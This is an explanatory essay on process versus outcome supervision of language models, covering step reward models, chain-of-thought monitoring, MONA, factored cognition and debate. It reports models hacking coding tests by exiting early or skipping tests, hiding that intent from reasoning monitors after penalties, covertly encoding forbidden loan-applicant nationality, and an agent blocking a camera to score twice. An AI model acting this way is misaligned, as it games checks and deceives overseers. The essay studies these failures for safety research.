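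Adding up step rewards can also optimize the wrong quantity, since a proof is valid only if every step is correct. A 100-step argument with 99% accuracy at each step has 99 correct steps on average, but only about a 37% chance of having no errors.

I don't think Emadi's result shows that long reasoning needs step labels to produce right answers. If good and bad early steps lead to nearly the same chance of success, perhaps because the model usually catches its mistakes, then failing to tell them apart matters little for now to a developer who cares only about the answer, though it matters more to someone who needs every step to be valid.

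### Step rewards without step labels

A developer can give different steps different rewards without asking anyone to label them. Jia and colleagues also proved that a suitable reward for a step is its advantage, the change it makes to the expected result. Suppose one step lowers the chance of a right answer from 0.9 to 0.7 and another raises it from 0.1 to 0.4. Rewarding the chance of success after each step would favour the first (0.7 against 0.4), while rewarding the advantage would favour the second (+0.3 against −0.2). They showed that rewarding the chance of success can lead to worse policies.

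Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention as a Compass*, trained models with rewards of roughly this kind. Their method finds early steps that later parts of the solution attend to strongly, has the model continue from there several times, and credits each step according to how many continuations succeed. Across six mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 57.2%, compared with 55.0% when trained with DeepSeek's answer-only method. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 68.7%, compared with 66.3%. The method also changes which problems the model practises on, so finer credit may not explain the whole gain.

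These step values come from the same kind of estimate that misled the Qwen team's scorers. Mistaking later success for truth does less harm here, because the training is meant to increase later success. The method has the form of process supervision, but its only source of information is the answer key.

Rewarding steps can still help a weak model when correct steps are available for comparison. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, rewarding either the final answer or the share of steps that matched the calculations in a reference solution. Accuracy was 63.7% with step rewards and 53.8% with outcome rewards. A model this small may seldom reach the right answer on harder problems, so partial credit gives it more to learn from.

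The reasoning did not improve along with the answers. On 45 questions, the researchers rated 22% of the step-rewarded model's solutions as logically valid, compared with 40% for the outcome-rewarded model. The step-rewarded model wrote long, repetitive solutions that sometimes contradicted themselves. Giving 90% of the weight to steps and 10% to the answer raised validity to 60%, at an accuracy of 61.1%. The sample is small, but the low validity is plausible because the reward only compared calculations with a reference, so a solution could be rewarded for correct calculations even if its argument made no sense.

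### Learned judges of proofs

Final-answer rewards can't be used for proofs, because the statement to be proved is already known and there is no separate answer to check against a key. A proof in ordinary language may also look convincing despite a gap in the middle. DeepSeek, which had argued against learned scorers for reasoning in January 2025, had built one for proofs by November. The verifier in its DeepSeekMath-V2 system reads a whole proof, lists its faults and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor gaps and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed.

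DeepSeek trained the verifier on scores from human experts. The verifier could be rewarded for a correct score even if the faults it reported did not exist, so the company trained another model to check whether they were real. DeepSeek then used the verifier's scores to train the model that writes proofs, and also rewarded that model for assessing its own work accurately. With a large amount of computation at test time, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition.

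A verifier of this kind judges the argument as a whole, without a fixed definition of a step or separate scores to multiply. It can overlook a false start that the writer has corrected. The proof is both the outcome and the process, so the old distinction between the two is no longer very useful for describing the reward. The surviving part of the 2023 approach is the idea that a learned model can judge reasoning well enough to provide a training reward.

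Training a model to judge reasoning steps may not require people to label those steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) had a model reason about proposed solutions to problems, label every step and then give a verdict on the whole solution. The model received a reward of 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong, regardless of its step labels.

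Step scorers improved anyway. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's ProcessBench score rose from 60.3 to 85.2 after the model was trained on 3,200 solutions. It beat two much newer general models prompted to do the same job, GPT-5.4-Instruct at 79.4 and Claude-4.7-Opus at 79.3, but trailed OpenAI's older o1-mini at 87.9. The scorer trained on OpenAI's human labels had reached only 56.5, but it was built on an earlier model, so that gap doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. A better comparison applies different methods to one Qwen3 model. The new method scored 77.7, compared with 61.7 for a recent method based on continuations and 26.7 for an older outcome-only method using the same 3,200 solutions.

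Fan and colleagues explain the effect with an inequality. The information that the model's reasoning contains about which steps are correct is at least

(uncertainty about the verdict before reasoning) − (uncertainty due to wrong verdicts) − (uncertainty about the verdict that remains once the correct step labels are known)

Suppose the verdict starts as a coin toss, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the model is still wrong 10% of the time after reasoning, that subtracts about 0.47 bits. If the step labels almost settle the verdict, the remaining uncertainty subtracts another 0.1 bits, so the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps. The guarantee disappears if the model can guess the verdict before reasoning, if its verdicts remain inaccurate afterward, or if correct steps often lead to bad outcomes or incorrect steps to good ones.

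That last condition often fails for agents. An agent can take a foolish action and still complete its task, or act sensibly and fail because a website is down. On a benchmark of agents' work, the same training raised the model's accuracy at finding the first bad action only from 43.7% to 49.1%, averaged over four sets of tasks. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that an agent's action, unlike a step in mathematics, is not clearly correct or incorrect, so researchers building process reward models for agents must estimate its correctness from eventual outcomes.

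### Beyond mathematics

Most work on step scorers still concerns formal reasoning, according to *PRO-Step* (2026), which applies them to systems that look up documents as they answer. Each step there needs two checks, one on the logic and one on whether the retrieved passage supports it. The iron review would need both checks too, because a step such as "This trial was randomised, so include it" can fail if the trial was not randomised or if being randomised was not sufficient. *BioPRM* (2026) extends the approach to laboratory work with a model that judges each step of a biological protocol, since judging by the outcome would require running the experiment.

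Some steps can be checked exactly, which avoids DeepSeek's objection to learned scorers. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, each component of a program declares the types of its input and output, and a computer checks every step against those declarations. This requires no labeling and leaves no neural scorer for the model to exploit during training. But the declarations cover only the form of a step. They could require that a list of trials contain trials, without showing that they were the right ones.

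### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published a full account of the rewards used to train their strongest models of 2026, or a comparison at that scale of training with and without step scores. DeepSeek's account of R1 is unusually detailed, but it describes a model from January 2025. OpenAI used rubrics to train its deep research agent. This is outcome supervision if the rubrics score only the finished report, but a rubric can also score how the agent produced it.

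Research papers only partly show what these companies do. Fan and colleagues describe process reward models as a key component of both training and the use of extra computation at test time, yet most published comparisons involve models hundreds of times smaller than DeepSeek's. Companies may also avoid scoring the reasoning for reasons unrelated to performance, since penalising what a model writes can teach it to hide its faults. Some uses of step scores would also be hard to detect from outside. For example, a developer could use a step scorer to select solutions for the training data, then reward only final answers during reinforcement learning. A description of the reinforcement learning alone would not reveal the step scorer.

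## Does training on the reasoning steps make a model safer or its faults harder to see?

Training on the reasoning steps can make a model safer or make its faults harder to see, depending on what the trainer judges and what else earns reward. In experiments at Google DeepMind, agents that earned no reward for the later results of their actions did not learn the cheating that agents learned under ordinary training. At OpenAI, a model that was penalized for writing about cheating but still rewarded for passing tests kept cheating and stopped writing about it.

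### Two predictions

The hope that stepwise training would be safer rests on Ought's argument that a system cannot game an outcome measure if training doesn't use one. If the system's only reward in the iron review comes from a reviewer who judges each decision to include or exclude a trial, it gains nothing by writing a conclusion that pleases the reader.

This argument holds only if the final result earns no reward and the steps the reviewer approves are the ones that produce the result. Training on a chain of thought often meets neither condition, because developers usually still reward the final answer, and the written reasoning may leave out what produced that answer.

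The opposing prediction is that rewarding visible reasoning teaches a model what to write but not what to do. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes the chain of thought as an intermediate product of learning, like a network's internal numbers except that people can read it. Training shapes it to help the model produce outputs that earn high reward. Nothing in that process preserves details that matter only to a monitor (a model or program that reads another model's work and flags misbehaviour).

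Penalizing a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning could backfire. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coding model earns 1 for passing the tests and loses 0.8 whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. Honest work passes 30% of the time, and a shortcut always passes. Honest work then earns 0.3 on average, a shortcut the model mentions earns 0.2, and one it doesn't mention earns 1. A bigger penalty would lower the reward for open cheating but leave the reward for silent cheating at 1. If the model almost always mentions its shortcuts at first, the penalty may still reduce cheating for a while, until the model cheats silently often enough for training to reinforce it.

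### OpenAI's coding experiment

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known test of these predictions, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They were training a reasoning model from the same family as OpenAI's o3-mini to change existing code so that a set of tests passed. The model learned two general ways to pass without doing the work. One stopped the program early in a way that the grader counted as success, and the other made the testing software skip the tests.

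The researchers used GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, as the monitor. It caught 95% of these hacks when it could read the monitored model's reasoning, but only 60% when it saw the actions alone, such as the code the model wrote and the commands it ran. In its reasoning, the model often explicitly wrote that it intended to get round the tests. Without the reasoning, the monitor had to infer from the code whether an odd line was a cheat or a mistake.

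Baker and colleagues then added the monitor's verdict on the model's reasoning to the training reward. A little of this training made the model somewhat more capable and better behaved. With more of this training, the model still cheated at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention, so the monitor could no longer detect the cheating from the reasoning. The monitor raises fewer alarms in both phases, so a developer who watched only the number of alarms could mistake the hidden cheating for further progress.

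### An accidental penalty at Google

OpenAI applied its penalty on purpose, but Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. During the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of cases in which the model hacked without mentioning it rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

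These percentages measure different things, but they can be roughly compared by converting them to counts. If a 26% rise in the telltale features means 26% more hacks, then 100 hacks at the start become 126 at the end. Hacks the model doesn't mention in its reasoning rise from about 11 to 46, while those it mentions fall from about 89 to 80. Someone counting the mentioned hacks would have seen a decline of about a tenth, and someone counting suspicious words a decline of more than half, although the true number rose by about a quarter.

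A model's wording may change during training for many reasons, but in a comparable Google run where the grader could no longer see the thoughts, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty is therefore the most likely reason the penalized model mentioned its hacks less often, though not necessarily the reason it hacked more, since ordinary reinforcement learning can also increase hacking. Even at the end of the penalized run, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, so its reasoning was still worth reading.

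*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes Google's figures and notes that Gemini models have generally been better than OpenAI's at controlling the content of their chains of thought. Training on reasoning could be one cause of this, but one small run is too little evidence to tell.

### When the trainer judges only the answer

After the 2025 experiment, OpenAI proposed keeping reasoning informative by training only against monitors that see a model's outputs. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, published later that year, found that this does not fully protect the reasoning and identified two ways the effect of such training can spread to it.

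The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may generalise and produce safe-looking reasoning too.

The other comes from the way reinforcement learning assigns credit. A model writes its answer after its reasoning, and each word depends on those before it, so reasoning that looks safe makes an answer that looks safe more likely. When such an answer earns a reward, training also reinforces the reasoning that led to it, much as DeepSeek's method reinforced everything in a correct solution, including false starts. Suppose a grader marks down iron reviews that say a trial was ignored. A model that writes in its reasoning that it will ignore a trial is more likely to say so in the review, so it tends to score lower than one that ignores the trial without mentioning it. Training therefore favours the less informative reasoning, even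 though the grader never reads it.

Using separate networks for reasoning and answering should limit generalisation, and a reward that adjusts only the words of the answer should limit the spread of credit. In the paper's tests, mitigations for the two mechanisms gave a better combination of task performance and monitorability. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating, from what the observer can see.

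### OpenAI's rule

OpenAI has nonetheless tried never to supervise the chain of thought. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explains that much of a modern model's capability comes from thinking in writing. If developers optimize the results of that thinking but do not supervise the thinking itself, training gives the model no direct incentive to hide misaligned ideas there. A monitor can then watch the process that makes the model more capable. Pachocki adds that this does not reveal harmful tendencies the model can act on without written reasoning.

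The rule affected OpenAI's products as well as its training. When the company released o1-preview, its first public reasoning model, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make the text presentable and secondarily to stop others from training their own models on it. Hiding the text may keep it informative, but it also means that almost no one outside OpenAI can inspect it.

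This is nearly the opposite of Ought's advice to supervise the steps and avoid optimizing for outcomes. OpenAI optimizes for outcomes, accepts that the model may learn to game them, and relies on reading the unsupervised steps to catch it when it does.

Pachocki also reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describe the same trend.

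Companies have also broken the rule by mistake. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the outside AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses several released OpenAI models whose chain of thought was visible to some of the graders during training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts. Anthropic made a similar error with Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, exposing the reasoning in 8% of episodes.

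OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that its measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected training. Redwood agreed that serious damage was unlikely and judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had. Its remaining concern is about rare statements. If the model mentioned a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered the score only in those attempts, about 15 in every million overall, the average score would hardly change. But frontier training runs are so large that the model might still learn not to mention the goal, while its reasoning stayed informative about everything else and the monitorability measure did not change.

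Redwood put the chance that the training had suppressed something of this kind at perhaps 3%. It thought a monitor would probably still catch such a model if it tried to do damage, because the model would have to reason about the damaging action. The main loss would be early evidence that the model had a misaligned goal.

Redwood also warned against focusing too much on this one error. Pressure on outputs may affect a model's reasoning more than a small amount of accidental grading does. Training new models on text from older ones, whose reasoning may already have become less informative, may also have a larger effect.

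### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

Anwar and colleagues agree that pressure can degrade a chain of thought, but they conclude from the same evidence that developers should deliberately train models to be monitorable, in a separate stage after the main training.

Their method does not ask a monitor which thoughts are bad. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. Every chain then earns a reward according to how much it helps to predict its own output:

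reward = [log P(output, given its own reasoning) − log(average P(output, given each of the sampled chains))] / output length

Suppose a one-word answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after the only other chain. The average is 0.5, so the reward is ln(0.8 / 0.5), or about 0.47. If the answer were equally likely after either chain, an observer who read the reasoning could predict it no better than from the prompt alone, and the reward would be zero.

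A model could raise this score by inventing a private code that predicts its answers but means nothing to a reader. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues limit how far training can change the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning. They also concentrate the reward on the least informative reasoning chains, so the model cannot raise its score just by improving chains that are already clear.

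In one test, researchers first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. The results below are from before and after the new training stage. Separate, hidden tests showed which solutions were correct.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that were hacks | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Hacks the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
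| Honest solutions it wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Truly correct solutions | 11.2% | 48.6% |

The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining hacks. Without the limit on changed outputs, it caught 54.5% of them but wrongly flagged 20.1% of honest solutions. The method also worked on a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, whose reasoning had become less complete and less readable after the researchers trained it to be brief. On one set of science questions, the new training recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

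These results are evidence against the claim that training on reasoning always makes it less informative, but they do not show that the method is safe for a frontier model, since the researchers acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model will not learn to manipulate its reasoning.

### MONA

The best case for process-based training comes from an experiment that rewarded actions and removed the incentive to aim at later results. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses cheating that takes several steps, none of which would be enough alone. For example, an agent that writes its own tests might write correct but very easy tests, then write poor code that passes them.

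Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits each action with everything that follows:

value of an action = reward now + expected later rewards

MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", replaces the last term with a judgement:

value of an action = reward now + overseer's approval now

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what the action leads to. In the programming example, writing easy tests might earn no reward itself but add 0.7 to the expected reward for the code. Ordinary training would credit that 0.7 to the tests and reinforce writing them. MONA rewards them only if the overseer considers them good preparation. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose individual steps make sense to the overseer at the time.

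Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later situations or rewards. But it does have an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making a poor action look wise. Byrnes's worry about explanations that turn into manipulation therefore still applies within each step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps no larger than an overseer can judge accurately.

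#### The loan experiment

In one of the three test environments, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, processed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewrite alone whether to grant the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that the rewarded decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. An agent that followed the rules could therefore be right at most about 70% of the time, while one that somehow kept track of nationality could be right every time.

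The ordinary agent and the MONA agent received the same penalties and rewards. They differed only in whether the result of the loan decision also influenced how the agent learned to write the summary.

With ordinary training, the agent scored higher than should have been possible without using nationality, although the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The summaries conveyed nationality through subtle differences in wording. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application and kept the same decision as the correct one. The ordinary agent's performance fell sharply. The MONA agent had scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality, and the change did not affect its performance.

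Pipelines seem to offer protection by limiting what each stage receives. In the loan experiment, the program passed only the rewritten application to the deciding stage, just as the iron review could pass on only the accepted studies. This limit was not enough once training adjusted both stages for a shared result, because the rewritten application could carry the forbidden information.

The experiment is weaker evidence that penalties cause concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still did not mention nationality, and still conveyed it indirectly. The researchers suspect that the model already tended to avoid discussing nationality before this training, so the reward for correct decisions was enough to produce the hidden signal even without the penalty.

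#### What MONA gives up

In the loan experiment, MONA lowered measured accuracy by as much as 30 percentage points, but only because the agent did not use information it was not supposed to use. In the programming experiment, MONA also earned less measured reward than ordinary training, but its code did better on high-quality tests the agent had not seen.

Training a model on an overseer's approval of each step gives worse results when the final measure is right and the best strategy would surprise the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but proved to be brilliant. An overseer who approved moves that looked promising would probably not have rewarded it. Missing such a move is purely a loss in a game with a perfect score, but when the score is imperfect, nobody can easily tell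 whether a baffling strategy is brilliant or exploits a fault in the score.

Developers can compromise by training a model to plan a few steps ahead. In a small simulated world, an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera was meant to end the task after one box. The agent became more likely to complete the task as the researchers extended its planning horizon, especially when the approval was inaccurate. But with a long enough horizon, it learned to block the camera with one box and score twice.

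The approval also takes a lot of effort to produce. When the researchers calculated it by having a fixed copy of the model finish each loan decision and scoring the result, the hidden signalling returned. That seems to rule out the low-effort method mathematics researchers use to label steps, which is to continue a partial solution and check the answer. Even a prediction market could reward a hack, because traders might notice it, correctly expect it to score well and bid up its approval without telling the overseer why.

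Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems and suggest better monitoring first. They expect MONA to become useful when agents can find strategies that people can't evaluate. Their evidence comes from two-step tasks and a toy world. It shows that removing the incentive can work, but not how much capability a large agent would lose over hundreds of steps.

### Judging actions and reading thoughts

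These experiments differ in what the overseer judges and in whether the judgement affects training.

| | Used as a training target | Kept as a record |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | MONA prevented some multi-step cheating, but pressure on outputs can also change the reasoning | The monitor in OpenAI's coding experiment caught 60% of hacks |
| Written thoughts | Penalties at OpenAI and Google made hacks harder to see, while Anwar and colleagues' reward made them easier to see | The same monitor caught 95% of hacks |

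If an overseer's disapproval teaches an agent not to delete a file, the file is safe, but disapproval of a sentence about deleting the file may teach the agent to leave out the sentence and delete the file anyway. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) finds that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone, so a developer who trains away incriminating sentences may lose the better source of evidence.

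Some text can count as both reasoning and action. The rewritten loan application was also an action because the next stage depended on it. A proof that DeepSeek's verifier scores is likewise a product, and the developer can judge it without grading the reasoning the model wrote beforehand. Messages between agents are harder to classify. They can cause harm, which is a reason to supervise them, but they may also contain the planning that an overseer most wants to read. A developer could give each agent a private space for reasoning that no grader sees and treat everything that leaves it as an action, though grading the messages could still affect what the agent writes in private.

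## Can a question too hard to check be split into parts that people can check?

People can check a hard question in parts if someone already knows how to divide it and each part makes sense with little context. The evidence that this works for open-ended questions is much weaker. MONA and other forms of process supervision depend on an overseer who can judge each step, and factored cognition tries to make that possible by keeping the steps small. Trials of factored cognition have had mixed results, partly because a flaw can lie in how the parts fit together, and someone who sees only one part is unlikely to notice it.

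### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned factored cognition into a training method for tasks that no person can do or judge alone. In this method, called iterated amplification, a person splits a question into parts, copies of a model answer the parts, the person combines the answers, and the model learns to give the combined answer directly.

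One of their examples is choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A person, H, asks the current model, X, to compare the designs' costs, then their usefulness, then their risks. H reads the replies, decides how much each consideration should count, and picks a design. Training runs four processes at once:

1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help, and a program records every sub-question and answer.
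2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers.
3. H′ and X together answer many more questions without H.
4. X learns to predict those answers from the questions alone.

The model X answers at random at first, so the human H can answer only the questions that need no help. X learns those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones for X, and X learns these answers too. If every question splits into five parts and the process runs for ten rounds, X's answer replaces working through a tree with 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, small questions at the bottom. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes the combination of a human and a model M as Amp(M), and defines the simplest version of the method as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M).

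Programs that mastered Go and chess learned in a way similar to iterated amplification, by training a network to imitate a slower search that used the same network. The rules of those games determined who won, but iterated amplification has no outside score, so the only definition of a good transit system is the one implicit in how the human, H, combines the answers to the subquestions.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy tasks. In one, the model, X, received a table that maps each of 64 items to another item, and had to work out where an item would end up after many moves. To find where it ends up after 13 moves, the system asks X where the item will be after six, asks X again starting from there, and looks up the last move in the table. X can therefore help with a 13-move question once it has learned to handle six moves.

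A hand-written program, rather than a person, split the questions. The researchers consulted it between 6,000 and 24,000 times for each task, whereas ordinary supervised training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification learned all five tasks, but it used about twice as much computation per question and somewhat more training steps than supervised training. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments did not show whether people can split interesting real-world questions.

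The method also leaves an overseer little to read. The finished X answers directly, and the developer discards the tree of sub-questions. Christiano and colleagues expected X to find shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole, and thought this flexibility important because solving the parts separately can be very inefficient. Decomposition supplies the training targets, but the trained X is as opaque as a translation network. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes a variant meant to compensate for this, in which Amp(M) also oversees M during training.

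### How much context each part needs

Iterated amplification assumes that a person coordinating several copies of the model being trained can do better than one copy. Even if ten copies together did only 10% better than one, the model could still learn from them. Christiano and colleagues support the assumption by pointing to human organisations, which often outperform individuals despite internal politics and conflicting incentives that copies of the model need not have.

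Factored cognition also assumes that people can answer each part of a question with little context. Christiano and colleagues hoped that a person could ask about the risks of a hundred-page design without reading it, by splitting the question until each part depended on an isolated fact. Organisations are weaker evidence for this assumption, because employees spend months learning how their work fits with everyone else's, and a good engineer may notice a risk in a design because of something they read in an unrelated document.

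Ought (2020) tested the assumption with people. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it, choosing one they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Judges who had not read the review each saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The system accepted a claim only if every step passed.

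The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgements. For each version, Ought chose the pass mark that accepted the most true claims while ensuring that at least 80% of the accepted claims were true.

| What the judges could see | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
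| One step of an argument with subclaims and quotations | 91% | 42% | 69% |

Judging in steps helped, but by less than the table suggests. About half the claims were false, so rejecting everything would have been right about 51% of the time. Ought also tuned the pass marks after seeing the results, and a different setting lowered the accuracy of the full arguments from 69% to 59%. The data could not show whether adding subclaims worked better than quotations alone.

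At one pass mark, nine false claims got through, and in eight cases the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, Ebert called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. Clues to their age were scattered through his review, and no 200-character quotation could include them all. A judge who saw only the quotations therefore had good reason to believe a claim that anyone who had read the review would have rejected.

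In another case, the conclusion did not follow from the subclaims. The claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but the reviewer was excited because of the film's artistic treatment of history. The expert arguing against the claim could only quote the review, and so could not point out the missing step. Ought suggested allowing explanations as well as quotations, but had not tried it.

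True claims failed for similar reasons. One reviewer conveyed approval through a long description of a character's miserable encounters with other people, and no single sentence revealed much about the film's quality. A larger tree might capture this effect, but the judges would also have more steps to get wrong.

### Summaries of summaries

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) applied decomposition to a longer task. Its GPT-3 models could read only 2,048 tokens at once, so a program cut each book into passages. A model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book.

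Human labellers wrote summaries at some points in the tree and compared pairs of the model's summaries at others. They needed only the text being summarised, which might be a passage or a set of earlier summaries. Collecting the same data for whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example, because labellers would have had to read the books. As in MONA, the training gave a summary no credit for what happened later in the tree.

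The best summaries matched human-written ones for about 5% of books. Many left out important details or missed the broader context. For example, the best summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* from a model trained with reinforcement learning covered health care reform and the raid on Osama bin Laden, but omitted the childhood, marriage and early career that a human summary included. A model trained only to imitate people mentioned that someone called Laura had breast cancer, without explaining why she mattered to the book. Her illness may well have belonged in the summary of one passage, but readers of the final summary lacked the context to understand it.

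Wu and colleagues had tried to prevent such problems by giving the model summaries of the preceding text from the same level of the tree. This makes the parts less independent, and an omission in one summary can affect later ones.

The tree makes some errors easy to find. If the final summary contains a doubtful claim, a reader can trace it through the intermediate summaries to the original passage. Omissions are harder to find because the reader does not know which branch to follow. Current models can summarize a whole book at once without the tree, but someone checking the summary might still want it.

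### Reading papers in parts

Ought later applied decomposition to tasks much closer to the iron review. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert and colleagues wrote programs that used language models to answer questions about scientific papers. When a program failed, they checked its intermediate answers to find the component responsible, then improved that component, for example by splitting it further or giving it more context.

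Accuracy was higher in the more decomposed versions, rising from 25% to 65% for describing the placebo used in a trial, from 53% to 70% for assessing whether participants had kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% for answering questions about language-processing papers. These gains came both from splitting the work and from researchers repairing it by hand. The readable steps clearly helped the researchers find what to repair. But Sutton's argument applies directly to such repairs, and a stronger model might reach the same accuracy by reading the whole paper.

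Splitting a question can also make the written reasoning more faithful. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic compared an ordinary chain of thought with a method in which a model wrote sub-questions, answered each in a separate context, and used the answers to settle the original question. To measure faithfulness, they cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the final answer changed. They also introduced biases, such as worked examples in which the correct option was always the first, and checked how much these swayed the model's answers.

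By these measures, answering sub-questions in separate contexts was considerably more faithful than a chain of thought. It was less accurate than a chain of thought but more accurate than answering immediately. In the iron review, a copy of the model that rates one trial's risk of bias would not be given the hopeful phrase in the user's question. The phrase could still influence which sub-questions the model generates and how it combines the answers, because the model is given the original question at both steps.

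Radhakrishnan and colleagues used prompts and did not train the parts together. In MONA's loan experiment, the rewritten application carried forbidden information once both stages were trained for the same result. Separate contexts might similarly lose some of their benefit if a developer trained the whole process on its final answers.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

A more serious objection is that some arguments can't be checked even by judges with unlimited patience. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), after running debates between people as a trial of AI debate. In one form of debate, a debater supports a claim by splitting it into parts, the opponent picks a part to dispute, and they repeat this until the disputed part is simple enough for a judge to settle. The judge has to examine only one path through the argument,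 but the method depends on the opponent being able to find the false part.

For example, let N be the product of two very large primes. A computer can quickly establish that N is not prime without finding either factor. A dishonest debater claims that N is prime and supports this with a million smaller claims, each stating that N has no factor within a certain range. The ranges cover every number from 2 to the square root of N, so exactly one claim is false. The honest debater knows that the argument is wrong but cannot identify the false claim, because that would mean finding a factor, which is infeasible for numbers this large. If the honest debater challenged a claim at random, the chance of picking the false one would be one in a million.

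The dishonest debater does not need to know where the flaw is either. It only has to produce an argument with enough plausible parts. The judge could reject any long argument that an opponent calls flawed, but a dishonest opponent could then defeat sound arguments by calling them flawed.

Ought's film reviews contained flaws that better judges or better rebuttals might have caught, but obfuscated arguments are a problem even if every judge is perfect and every step is easy to understand. They are particularly worrying for iterated amplification, because the model X could learn from a wrong conclusion whose supporting answers all looked sound to the human H.

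### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a reply in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI system, the prover, splits a claim into parts, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. The prover must then choose a part and argue that its estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part.

The estimator does not have to find the flaw. With 100 ranges in the example above, an estimator that knows N is not prime could give each range claim a 99% probability of being true, which amounts to expecting one false claim without knowing which it is. To defeat the estimator, the prover would have to show that 99% was badly wrong for a particular range. It can't do that reliably unless it knows where the factor is, so the difficulty of finding the factor now hinders the dishonest debater instead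 of protecting it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with computing power comparable to its opponent's. The most important assumption is stability, which means that small changes to the probabilities of the parts must not change the conclusion. The range argument is unstable. If N were prime, every range claim would be true, but lowering the probability of each from 100% to 99% would leave only a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that all 100 were true. An honest prover could therefore lose with this argument and would need a more robust one.

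A conclusion supported by many partly independent studies, such as one about iron supplements, may well be stable, because it doesn't depend on any single study. A mathematical proof usually isn't stable, since one false step can invalidate it. The guarantee also requires that people judge the simplest claims accurately and that training produces debaters who play close to the best available strategy. The theorem doesn't establish how often important arguments about policy or AI safety are stable, which remains an open question.

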